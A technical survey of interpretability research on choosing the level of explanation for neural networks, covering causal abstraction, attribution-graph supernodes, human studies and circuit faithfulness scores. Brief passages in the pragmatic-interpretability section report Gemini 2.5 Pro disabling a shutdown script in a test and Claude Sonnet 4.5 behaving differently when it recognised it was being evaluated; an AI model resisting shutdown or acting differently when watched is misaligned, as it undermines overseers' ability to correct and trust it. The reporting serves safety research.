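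CAE isn't entirely neutral between levels either. Merging the values of an output variable can hide a disagreement but can't create one, so an explanation that predicts less precisely will tend to have a lower error. The test of unmapped variables can instead favor finer explanations. In the adding network, the neuron $c$ corresponds to no variable in the algorithm, although it carries $z$ to the output. The algorithm is an exact abstraction by the original definition, but disturbing $c$ changes the total, which would count as an error under CAE. To avoid this error, a researcher would have to add a variable for $c$, which makes the explanation finer, or declare that $c$ is an internal part of a step and exempt it from the test. Méloux and colleagues use this exemption in most of their systems. It is reasonable when one knows how the system works, but researchers studying a trained network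 are often still trying to find out which parts are internal and which are irrelevant.

### Proportional causes

Causal abstraction needs a further principle to choose between valid levels. One candidate is proportionality, the principle behind Stephen Yablo's example of the bird that pecks at anything red. A cause should be specific enough to bring about its effect, but no more specific. James Woodward, the philosopher most closely associated with interventionism, adopted a version of this idea. On his account, explaining something means showing how it would change under interventions, and a proportional explanation gets the pattern of changes right without including differences that don't matter.

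In the adding network, proportionality favours $S = 7$ over "$a = 9$ and $b = 2$" as an explanation of the output, because $a = 12$ and $b = 5$ would have had the same effect. This reason for moving up a level does not depend on brevity or the reader's convenience.

Laura Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's "Variables Problem"*, argues that interventionism doesn't secure this result. Suppose we explain the pecking with a variable that has just two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the bird from pecking, and changing it back makes the bird peck again. Pecking depends on this variable as systematically as it depends on whether the target is red, so interventionism doesn't explain why the broader variable is better. Requiring the variable to cover every possibility creates another problem. The bird might also peck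 if somebody offered it food, so the values would have to be "something is present that makes the bird peck" and "nothing is", which is perfectly proportional but explains almost nothing.

The trivial model of Pîslar and colleagues has the same defect. If we want a cause exactly proportional to the total of three numbers, the best choice is the total itself. Proportionality therefore needs limits on which variables are allowed, much as alignment needs limits on the map. *Causal Abstraction* endorses proportionality only "for a given explanatory purpose", which implies that the network alone doesn't supply those limits.

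### Causal emergence and causal closure

In two more ambitious proposals, the system itself determines the right level. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed the first in *Quantifying Causal Emergence Shows That Macro Can Beat Micro* (2013). They put a system into each of its possible states equally often and measure how much information its current state gives about what happens next, a quantity called effective information. If a coarse description has more effective information than a detailed one, the higher level has more causal power, and they call this causal emergence.

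Consider a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it jumps at random to one of those seven. From the eighth, it stays where it is. If we choose among the eight states with equal probability, the effective information is

$$3 - \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2 7 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

Merging the first seven states into one leaves a system with two states, which always stays in the one it is in. Choosing between the two states with equal probability therefore gives exactly 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher because it discards the random jumps.

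But the two calculations use different interventions. At the detailed level, we put the system into the eighth state one time in eight, and at the coarse level one time in two. Both descriptions give 1 bit if we use the eighth state half the time at both levels, and 0.54 bits if we use it an eighth of the time. A coarse description can never carry more information than the detailed one under the same interventions, so the apparent gain comes entirely from changing them. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) make a similar criticism in *Causal Emergence*, objecting that the uniform distribution is not part of the system under study. Hoel's choice has a rationale, since it measures what a mechanism can do regardless of which states are common. But using every state equally often means something different for each way of dividing up the states, and the measure was supposed to justify the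 choice of division.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the Natural World*, avoid this comparison. They look for levels that are closed, meaning that the high-level variables predict their own future as well as the full detailed state would. Their model is software, where a programmer can predict what a program will do next from its variables, and knowing the voltages in the chip wouldn't improve the prediction. The two-state description above is closed because knowing which of the seven states the system was in doesn't help predict whether it will stay among them.

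Closure excludes most ways of grouping a system's parts. In the adding network, if we treat the layers as successive moments, $S$ alone doesn't predict the output as well as the hidden neurons do, so an explanation that mentioned only $S$ would fail. But the pair of $S$ and $Z$ passes, as do the three neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the total on its own. Rosas and colleagues expect this, and describe a hierarchy of nested closed levels. In a trained network, few levels are likely to be exactly closed. In the middle layers of Pîslar and colleagues' adding model, every informative hypothesis was only partly right, which suggests that the boundaries between levels can be unclear. Before looking for a level, a researcher would have to decide how much departure from exact closure to tolerate.

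## The view that the user's purpose sets the level

Several levels of description can be causally accurate at once, so causal accuracy isn't enough to choose between them. On this view, the right level depends on the reader's question and on what the reader can do with the answer. Someone who repairs MOS 6502 processors needs to know about logic gates, while someone who programs them needs to know about instructions.

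### Questions and interests

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a general version of this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that context determines what the question means. Context supplies the contrast, which Craver and Kaplan also emphasise, and determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. Someone who asks why GPT-2 small continued a sentence with "Mary" may want to know which heads copied the name, or which training texts led the model to learn to copy names. A complete answer to one question doesn't help with the other.

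Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that a phenomenon embodies many causal patterns, and that researchers' interests determine which one they need to understand. On this view, letting the user's purpose set the level doesn't make explanation a matter of taste, because interests select a pattern but don't create it. In GPT-2 small, for example, the heads that both orders of the names share and the features that differ between them are equally real, and which to describe depends on the reader's question.

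If this is right, the same preference for detail can be a bias for one purpose and entirely appropriate for another.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted a practical version of this view in late 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now starts from a safety problem and measures progress with a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. It also recommends trying the simplest method first.

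Part of the motivation was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. The team judged progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error allowed a researcher to do. The team learned more from trying to use the features, for example in classifiers meant to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

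One of its case studies shows how coarse a sufficient explanation can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems in a test environment. The researchers wanted to know whether the model was resisting shutdown or had misunderstood its instructions. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explanation answered their question, although it names no internal parts and so isn't mechanistic.

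In a companion post, Google DeepMind judges that interpretability is good at providing qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore prefers goals that don't require high confidence in an explanation. For example, it would rather gather evidence about one suspicious action than try to prove that a model is safe.

Two replies dispute the change of direction. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that mechanistic understanding helps most when competing hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers will compare interpretability methods with simpler methods that ignore the network's internals, and will keep the interpretability methods that perform better, whether or not they produce understanding.

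The second objection has some merit, because a successful intervention may explain very little. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model appeared never to misbehave, largely because it recognised that it was being tested. Subtracting a single direction from its activations weakened this recognition, and the model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. This result was very useful, but it doesn't show how the model recognises a test or which parts are involved.

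### Four kinds of usefulness

"Useful" can mean at least four things. An explanation may help a reader predict what the model will do on new inputs, a property researchers call simulatability. It may help the reader find a fault in the model or change its behaviour. Or it may only give the reader a feeling of understanding.

An explanation can serve one purpose well and another badly. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare two people who want to understand an AI system that makes loan decisions. A rejected applicant wants to know the few factors that mattered most, to improve their next application. A compliance officer wants to know whether the system used gender at all, so they need a more detailed explanation of the same decision, one that includes even small influences.

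Predicting a model's answer also differs from knowing the right one. In a study of bird photographs, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) records separately whether participants identified the bird and whether they predicted the model's answer. Someone who knows birds well may fail to anticipate the model's mistakes. Participants' confidence averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong, so it was only a rough guide to accuracy.

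*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of systems that advise doctors, which found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the systems too much.

### Merging features into supernodes

Researchers already adjust the level of detail for their readers when they draw attribution graphs. The nodes of an attribution graph are the features or neurons that contributed to the output on a particular prompt, and the edges estimate how much each node influenced the others. The features often come from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to imitate an MLP layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

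These graphs are too large to read directly. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a short factual prompt to the small model Gemma-2-2B typically produces a graph with 600 to 5,000 features. Researchers make such graphs readable by merging features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the groups might be "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Together they give a simple explanation, in which the model works out the state and then recalls its capital.

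Grouping a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so several teams have tried to automate it. They define similarity in different ways.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons by what they do in the graph. They describe each neuron by two lists of numbers, one for how much each input word contributed to its activation and one for how much it raised or lowered each likely output. For any two neurons, they compute the similarity of the input lists, $a$, and of the output lists, $c$, counting negative values as zero. They combine these as

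$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

and average the result over the prompts in which both neurons appear. Suppose that two neurons respond to the same words, so that $a = 0.9$, but push the output in opposite directions, so that $c = 0$. An ordinary average would give a similarity of 0.45, but this formula gives zero, and the neurons will probably end up in different groups. A standard clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher chooses.

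The number of groups sets the level of detail, and Arora and colleagues chose it by hand: 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for another task. They also measured the quality of the groups in three ways, but these measures are of limited help in choosing the number. Two of them, how evenly sized the groups are and how often a group contains neurons with opposite effects, would give the best possible result if every neuron had its own group. The third compares how similar neurons are to others in their group with how similar they are to neurons outside it. It was higher for 64 groups than for 16 (0.19 against 0.07, where 1 is the maximum), but even 0.19 suggests that the groups aren't sharply separated.

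*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, writes a description of each feature from examples of text that activate it. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges groups that seem equivalent. This costs between 3 and 61 cents per graph.

Their instructions make the level of detail depend on the prompt. For the question about Dallas, the language model may merge neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate, because Texas is the step that leads to the answer. For a question about Atlanta, it would presumably keep Georgia separate. In practice, this is close to van Fraassen's idea, since the question determines which differences matter.

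Birardi and Paulo instead test how each feature responds to a few related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". They then use fixed rules to assign the feature one of four roles: detecting a particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting a particular output. They group features that share a role and a name. They describe the four roles as a deliberate simplification of a finer structure in the data. They set the rules' thresholds by trial and error on pilot examples and did not measure how much the groups depend on those thresholds.

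### Interventions on groups

If a group matches a real step in the computation, changing all its members together should change the model's behaviour accordingly. All three teams tested this and got fairly good results.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" (96.5 per cent probability). When Arora and colleagues switched off a group concerned with capital cities, the model answered "Texas" instead (93.4 per cent), as expected if it still identified the state but no longer went on to the capital. Switching off a "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off alone.

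Patel and colleagues tested 100 questions of this kind, half about US states and half about countries. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and amplifying it made the right answer more likely, even on questions the model initially got wrong.

In a harder test, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, to see whether the model would name the second state's capital. With Texas as the target, their automated groups succeeded for 40 of the 49 other states. Groups that a person had made for Texas succeeded for 38, and random features for none. (The groups for the original state came from the automated method in both cases.) The handmade Texas groups contained 21 features, against 458 in the automated ones. The automated version had a higher completeness score for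 the graph, 0.83 against 0.70, but the additional features barely changed control over the answer.

The automated groups did slightly better on questions about books than on state capitals, but much worse on products and paintings.

| Question | Swaps tried | Groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
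| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures count a swap as successful if any of several combinations of groups worked, after a search for a suitable strength. The random and influential features also got a search over strengths, so the groups' advantage is probably real. But a user with only one attempt would succeed less often.

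Switching off a group can also change a model's behaviour even when the group's label is misleading. Arora and colleagues studied prompts that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice, which it did 28 per cent of the time on one version. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 per cent, as the label suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56 per cent. A reader who relied on those two labels would have predicted the wrong direction both times.

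Groups can be too coarse as well. On arithmetic problems, Patel and colleagues found that their labels didn't capture the structure earlier research had identified. "Numbers" may be an adequate label in a sentence about a highway but not in an explanation of how a model adds.

### Studies with human readers

None of the three teams tested whether people predict or debug a model better when its features are grouped. Controlled studies of how much detail people can use have mostly used simpler explanations, such as short lists of rules, and few have used circuits or feature dictionaries.

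Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed a practice test. Participants read rules that supposedly described the food preferences or medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether changing the input would change it. The researchers varied the number of rules, their length, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts they introduced.

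Each extra rule added about one second to the response time, while each new concept added about six. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. That result doesn't show that detail is harmless, because the researchers excluded people who struggled with the practice questions and told the rest to put accuracy before speed.

The result about concepts is relevant to supernodes, because naming a group gives the reader a new concept to learn. Lage and colleagues found that giving a recurring combination of conditions its own name slowed people down by 8 seconds in the food version and 13 in the medical one, although they had expected it to make people faster. However, each name appeared only twice in the rules, so learning it saved little effort. A name like "Texas" needs no learning, and a less familiar one might be worth learning if it recurred across hundreds of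 graphs.

Nofshin and colleagues varied both the task and the explanation. They recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks, and showed them numbers indicating how much each input mattered to a decision about an alien patient. Some explanations were as faithful as possible, some had many of the numbers set to zero, and some stayed the same across similar cases. Participants practised on 10 examples and answered questions about 30 more.

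The best explanation depended on the task. Faithful explanations helped people notice that a decision had used a forbidden trait, while stable ones helped them work out what would happen if an input changed. Faithfulness also mattered when people predicted decisions, but under time pressure they did better with explanations that had fewer non-zero numbers. These results directly support the purpose view, although each combination of task and explanation had only about 10 participants, so only large differences would be reliable.

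There may also be a limit to how many parts of an explanation people can follow. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the output of a model that added up two weighted features, but not one that added up eight. A typical annotated graph has about eight groups. The comparison is only suggestive, because adding up weighted numbers in one's head is harder than following a story about Texas.

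The best level of explanation depends on the model as well as the user's purpose. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) discusses experiments in which people used heatmaps to work out which parts of an image a model relied on. When the model relied on the background, a coarse heatmap could show this clearly. When it relied on the veins or edges of leaves, coarse heatmaps were too blurred to pick them out, and people seemed to take longer to find the model's strategy, even though their purpose was the same.

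*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports two-hour sessions in which people used sparse autoencoder features to investigate a news classifier, including which features tended to occur with its mistakes. This is much closer to real debugging than rules about aliens. But the sessions were open-ended and didn't compare larger and smaller dictionaries, the experiment that would help most here.

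### Automated scores as substitutes for people

Human studies are slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to label and predict two features of an image model. At that rate, one person would need about 5,100 hours to do the same for the 24,576 features in one of Ge and colleagues' dictionaries.

Researchers therefore often use language models instead. One model, the explainer, writes a description of a feature. Another, the simulator, uses the description to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word in some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. Arora and colleagues extended this to groups, and compared a language model with a human expert on eight hand-made groups. The model and the expert scored about the same at describing what activates a group (0.77 and 0.78), and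 the model scored higher at describing effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The model had an advantage because it submitted the best of 20 attempts.

Narrow features are easier to label, so these scores might favour them. "The word Texas" describes a feature for that word almost completely, while any short description of a broad feature will miss some of its uses. Each feature also gets its score separately, so a dictionary that replaced one feature for repetition with hundreds of "this token comes next" features could score very well, even if no label mentioned repetition.

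This is plausible but has little direct evidence. Arora and colleagues' eight groups allow a rough check because some have much narrower labels than others. The table shows the language model's scores for three pairs.

| Narrower group | Broader group | What activates it (narrower, broader) | Effect on output (narrower, broader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Location | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.74 |
| Texas | State | 0.87, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.81 |
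| Say Austin | Say a capital | 0.44, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.73 |

The narrower group wins three of the six comparisons. This doesn't suggest a strong bias, but with so few groups, all from one prompt, it rules out very little. A proper test would compare the scores of broad and narrow features that explain the same behaviour equally well.

Patel and colleagues used a different score, which if anything favoured large groups. A language model read the description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for groups made by people, which had about 5 features each. For automated groups, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time when they had about 4 features and 93 per cent when they had about 26. The wrong options were features that didn't belong to any group. As the method groups more of the relevant features, those left over may be easier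 to rule out, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the larger groups are clearer.

Other scores reward detail by design. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) scores written explanations of the indirect-object task out of five, with one point each for naming specific heads, giving attention percentages, stating the prediction, and mentioning each of the two names. Explanations by a language model scored 99 per cent, and those from a fixed template scored 60 per cent. An explanation that the model "finds both names, discards the repeated John and outputs Mary" could score at most 60 per cent because it mentions no heads or percentages, though many readers would find it the clearest of the three. This is a very simple form of granularity bias, and Mahale acknowledges that no human readers evaluated the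 explanations.

A wider choice of levels can also raise an explanation's score. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes neurons in an image model using concepts for whole birds, parts of birds, or both. The mixed description scored highest, as expected when the search has more concepts to choose from. The separate descriptions still revealed things the mixed one left out.

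Human ratings avoid some of these problems, but they measure how well people feel they understand. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate from 0 to 100 how interpretable features were. Random features averaged 52.8, features from their subject-verb agreement circuit 62.3, and features from a circuit for classifying professions 81.5. The ratings don't show whether the crowdworkers could have used the features they found interpretable to predict anything.

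Another problem with using a language model to predict another model's output from an explanation is that the simulator can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues. If it can already guess that the capital is Austin, it will predict the answer correctly whether the explanation is detailed, vague or missing. *ConSim* (2025) treats such simulators as an approximation that can suggest which studies to run with people, which seems about right.

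### Useful but false

The main objection to this view is that people can find a false explanation useful. It may be easy to remember, give correct predictions on familiar inputs, and make its reader confident. If usefulness were the only standard, a simple false explanation of a network could count as better than a true one.

The usual reply is to apply a fidelity floor before considering usefulness. This is because, as Nofshin and colleagues point out, an explanation that assigns zero importance to every input is as sparse as possible but contains nothing that could help anyone. In their experiments, though, they fixed the sparsity first and then made the explanation as faithful as they could. Haider and colleagues propose the reverse, which is to fix the fidelity and then look for the smallest circuit. Only the rule that fixes fidelity guarantees that an explanation won't fall below the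 floor.

On the purpose view, the minimum level of detail an explanation needs also depends on the user. The compliance officer needs to know about a factor that changes one decision in a thousand, even though the loan applicant can do without it.

Researchers could look for the floor by experiment. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people learn to predict what a simulated AI will do from heatmaps that overlap with the truly important region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. The same design would work for circuits. Participants would see explanations of known fidelity at several levels of detail, and the results could show whether people tolerate more error in exchange for a simpler explanation.

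Even with a floor, the person who writes an explanation may not know who will use it or for what purpose, and a group that works for one question can hide a distinction that another requires. This is a good reason to keep the full graph available, so that a reader can open the "southern states" group and see what it contains. Birardi and Paulo's rules also help, because a researcher can trace each assignment to a particular threshold and change that threshold.

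### When the reader is an AI system

Every explanation above the floor may sometimes be too complicated for a person to understand. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* considers the worry that faithful explanations will become useless to us as models grow. It replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite their complexity, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. That is encouraging, but GPT-2 small is such a system, and its circuits are already hard to describe.

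AI systems could read some of these explanations instead. Google DeepMind's team wants to develop agents that use interpretability tools, and Patel and colleagues tried a simple version of this. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model rate how interesting each was. They reviewed the top 10 by hand and found two worth reporting. In one, features about rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. The model seemed to be planning to name a river.

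A reader that can process thousands of features needs groups less, so the preferred level should become finer. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) warns that if an explanation is complex, a machine's success with it is weak evidence that people could use it. However, machines don't necessarily benefit from all the available detail. *ConSim* had up to 500 concepts for some models but left the unimportant ones out of its prompts to language models, to avoid needlessly complicating the prompts.

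An AI reader also has to report to somebody, and the report may suit a coarser level than the search. An agent looking for a fault could search through individual neurons, then summarize the result for its user as five or six groups. To check the report, the user would need a prediction they could test without reading the neurons, such as what the model will answer when they switch off a particular group.

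## Do circuit scores reward finer detail?

There is a simple argument that faithfulness scores must favour finer circuits. An attention head consists of channels, the separate numbers it computes before writing its output (64 per head in GPT-2 small). Anyone can rewrite a circuit made of whole heads as a list of channels, by including every channel of each head. The new version keeps and ablates exactly the same activity, so it gets the same score. But a list of channels doesn't have to follow the boundaries between heads, so there are many more channel circuits to choose from. If $F$ is faithfulness and size is the share of the network that a circuit keeps, then for any share $s$

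$$\max_{\substack{\text{channel circuits} \\ \text{of size} \,\le\, s}} F \;\;\ge\; \max_{\substack{\text{head circuits} \\ \text{of size} \,\le\, s}} F$$

The same holds if the best score is the one closest to 1 instead of the highest, and whether we compare neurons with MLP blocks or connections with components. This is a fact about sets, so it needs no experiment, but it assumes that the ablation and the score stay the same at both levels and that the search finds the best circuit. Real searches often don't find it, which is how the finer circuits of Haider and colleagues could match GPT-2 small less closely than the edge-pruned ones.

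### Four heads and forty channels

Suppose four heads contribute 3.0, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 to a logit difference of 4.0, and that these contributions add up. The first head alone has a faithfulness of 75 per cent, the first three have 105 per cent, and all four have 100 per cent. Anyone looking for the highest score would therefore prefer three heads to the full network. Adding parts can also move the score further from 100 per cent, since adding the fourth head to the first lowers it from 75 to 70.

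Now split each head into ten channels, and suppose that three channels carry 2.9 of the first head's 3.0.

| | The first head | Three of its channels |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 75% | 72.5% |
| Share of the network | 25% | 7.5% |
| Number of parts | 1 | 3 |
| Bits needed to name the parts | 2 | 13.3 |

The last row is $\log_2 4$ for the head and $\log_2 \binom{40}{3}$ for the channels. Naming the head first and then three of its ten channels takes only 8.9 bits, but that is still more than four times the 2 bits needed to name the head alone. The two circuits are almost equally faithful, so which one looks simpler depends on how size is measured. The channels look simpler by share of the network, while the head looks simpler by the other two measures.

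In the inclusion argument, a circuit's size is its share of the network, and by that measure channels can have a large advantage over whole heads. If the second and third heads are as concentrated as the first, three channels from each carry 0.58 of that head's 0.6. Nine channels, three from each of the three heads, then recover 4.06 out of 4.0, or 101.5 per cent, using 22.5 per cent of the network. No whole head fits within that size, and the best circuit of whole heads at 25 per cent of the network recovers only 75 per cent.

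The channels do better here because a few of them account for most of their heads' contributions. This is a fact about the network and not yet a granularity bias, since an explanation is better when it leaves out idle channels. If every channel carried an equal tenth of its head's contribution, the best ten channels would be those of the first head, and splitting the heads would gain nothing at that size.

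### Parts that cancel

The reward for detail is harder to defend when small parts cancel each other. Suppose the model also has a fifth head, in which five channels contribute +0.5 each and the other five contribute −0.5 each. The head's total contribution is zero, so including it doesn't help a circuit made of whole heads. But a search over channels can add two of its positive channels to the three from the first head and get 3.9 out of 4.0, a faithfulness of 97.5 per cent with five of the 50 channels. The resulting circuit leaves out the second and third heads, which do contribute, and makes up the difference with two channels whose effect the rest of their head cancels.

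The other standard tests don't detect this. When contributions add up, removing the same parts from the circuit and the network lowers both scores by the same amount, so the incompleteness score of Wang and colleagues is 0.1 for every subset. The completeness measure of Marks and colleagues is always 1 minus faithfulness, which is only 2.5 per cent here. All five channels also pass a minimality test, because removing any one of them changes the score considerably.

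Niels and Iván found a simple example of the same problem in the definition of minimality, where splitting a useless node in two makes it look essential. In their network, one node performs the task perfectly by itself. Two others always output +1 and −1, and the network adds all three outputs. If we treat the constant pair as a single node, removing it changes nothing, so a circuit that includes it fails the minimality test. If we treat them as two nodes, removing either one ruins the answer, so both pass.

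In their example, a circuit containing the useful node and the +1 node gives wrong answers, so the completeness test counts it as incomplete. Removing the +1 node makes it complete, though one would expect an incomplete circuit to need more parts. Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality by removing groups of nodes as well as single ones, which would show that the constant pair is unnecessary. But finer graphs don't always make the minimality test easier to pass. If we add a node that sums +1 and −1 before passing the result on, the graph is finer still, and the full circuit fails because that node is useless.

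Real networks contain many parts that oppose each other. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 189 attention heads that does better alone than the whole model. On prompts that use symbols as labels, the intact model's margin is 0.55. Keeping only the circuit raises the margin by 0.89, while removing all heads lowers it by 0.69, so the circuit's normalised faithfulness is about 229 per cent. On balance, the omitted heads reduce the margin. Circuits made of whole heads can therefore score above 100 per cent too, but finer units give a search more chances to keep helpful parts and drop the ones that oppose them.

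Completeness is more informative when a network has redundant pathways and contributions don't simply add up. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits recovered at least 95 per cent of the model's probability for the right word. But ablating the same neurons in the full model reduced that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. In some of the others, the model apparently had another way to produce that word.

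Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report circuits with faithfulness scores far above and far below 1, the score of a circuit that matches the full model. They studied temporarily ambiguous sentences, such as "After the politician signed the bill", which might continue with a comma or with "was". For this type of sentence, a circuit of 65 SAE features in Pythia-70m scored 3.48, meaning that it preferred one continuation about three and a half times as strongly as the full model did. They think the circuit probably omits important features that favor the other continuation. For another type of sentence, a circuit of 155 features scored 0.20. In the larger Gemma-2-2b, circuits of 182 and 179 features scored only 0.23 and 0.07.

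As Hanna and Mueller included more features, the score moved unevenly from 3.48 towards 1, but it took many hundreds of features to get close in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma. So fine units don't guarantee a good score for a circuit small enough for a person to read. The features were still useful despite the poor score. Turning a few of them on or off reversed Pythia's preference between the two continuations, while doing the same to random features had no effect.

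### One circuit, many scores

The inclusion argument compares the best circuits at two levels. In practice, researchers often have one circuit that they can test at both levels, and either level can give the higher score. In 2022, Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit scored 87 per cent in a test that ablated whole heads at particular positions in the sentence. But Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, so Miller and colleagues tested it by ablating every connection it didn't include. The median score rose well above 100 per cent.

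The finer test is also more appropriate, because it matches the claim. But the higher score counts against the circuit if it is supposed to reproduce the model, and Miller and colleagues suggest that Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in their circuit if they had seen that score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by contrast, the coarser test gave the higher score. The effect of changing the level of detail evidently depends on whether the connections that the circuit leaves out help or hurt.

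Miller and colleagues also found that ablating at every position lowered the score, as did replacing averages with activations from other sentences. Computing the averages from more sentences raised it. The score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5 per cent, because the second prompt counts as 200 per cent. On the indirect-object circuit, the second method gave much higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Hanna and Mueller also averaged the ratios, which may account for part of their 3.48.

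These choices can determine which parts belong in the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of preceding characters that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, while setting them to zero destroys the information, so the connection belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automated search methods recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it. The methods had appeared to miss part of the circuit in an earlier evaluation because it defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the methods used activations from other inputs.

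A comparison between levels can easily introduce such differences by accident. If one team averages head activations over names and another sets SAE features to zero, the gap between their scores may come mostly from those methods rather than from the difference between heads and features.

### Measuring size across levels

*MIB* is the most systematic attempt to put circuits of different kinds on one scale. It scores a method by the faithfulness $f$ of the circuits $C_k$ that the method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the network's connections:

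$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

For CPR, the circuit performance ratio, higher is better. For CMD, the circuit-model distance, the ideal is 0. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing connections, and including some of a node's neurons counts as the same fraction of them:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

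where $N_u$ is the set of neurons in node $u$ and $N_C$ is the set of neurons in the circuit. This is a version of share of the network, the measure under which the inclusion argument applies. The table gives some of the CMD scores for one attribution method, applied to connections and to nodes.

| Task and model | Connections | Nodes | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
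| Indirect object, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Circuits built from individual connections score better than circuits built from whole nodes every time. *MIB* attributes this to how nodes count toward circuit size, since a circuit that needs only one of a node's connections has to include all of them. The preference for connections therefore comes partly from how size is measured.

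The four-head example gives a similar result. If we add parts from most to least helpful and draw straight lines between the resulting circuits, the CMD is about 0.22 for whole heads and 0.1 for the concentrated channels. If the channels within each head all contributed equally, heads and channels would both get 0.22. The score rewards splitting only when it separates strong parts from weak ones.

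Some evidence suggests that the advantage of connections reflects more than the accounting. *MIB* also tested methods on a model trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 means ranking every correct connection above every incorrect one, the connection-based method scored 0.81, the node-based one 0.62, and random circuits 0.44. But this test scores the ranking of connections, so a method that ranks nodes starts at a disadvantage here too.

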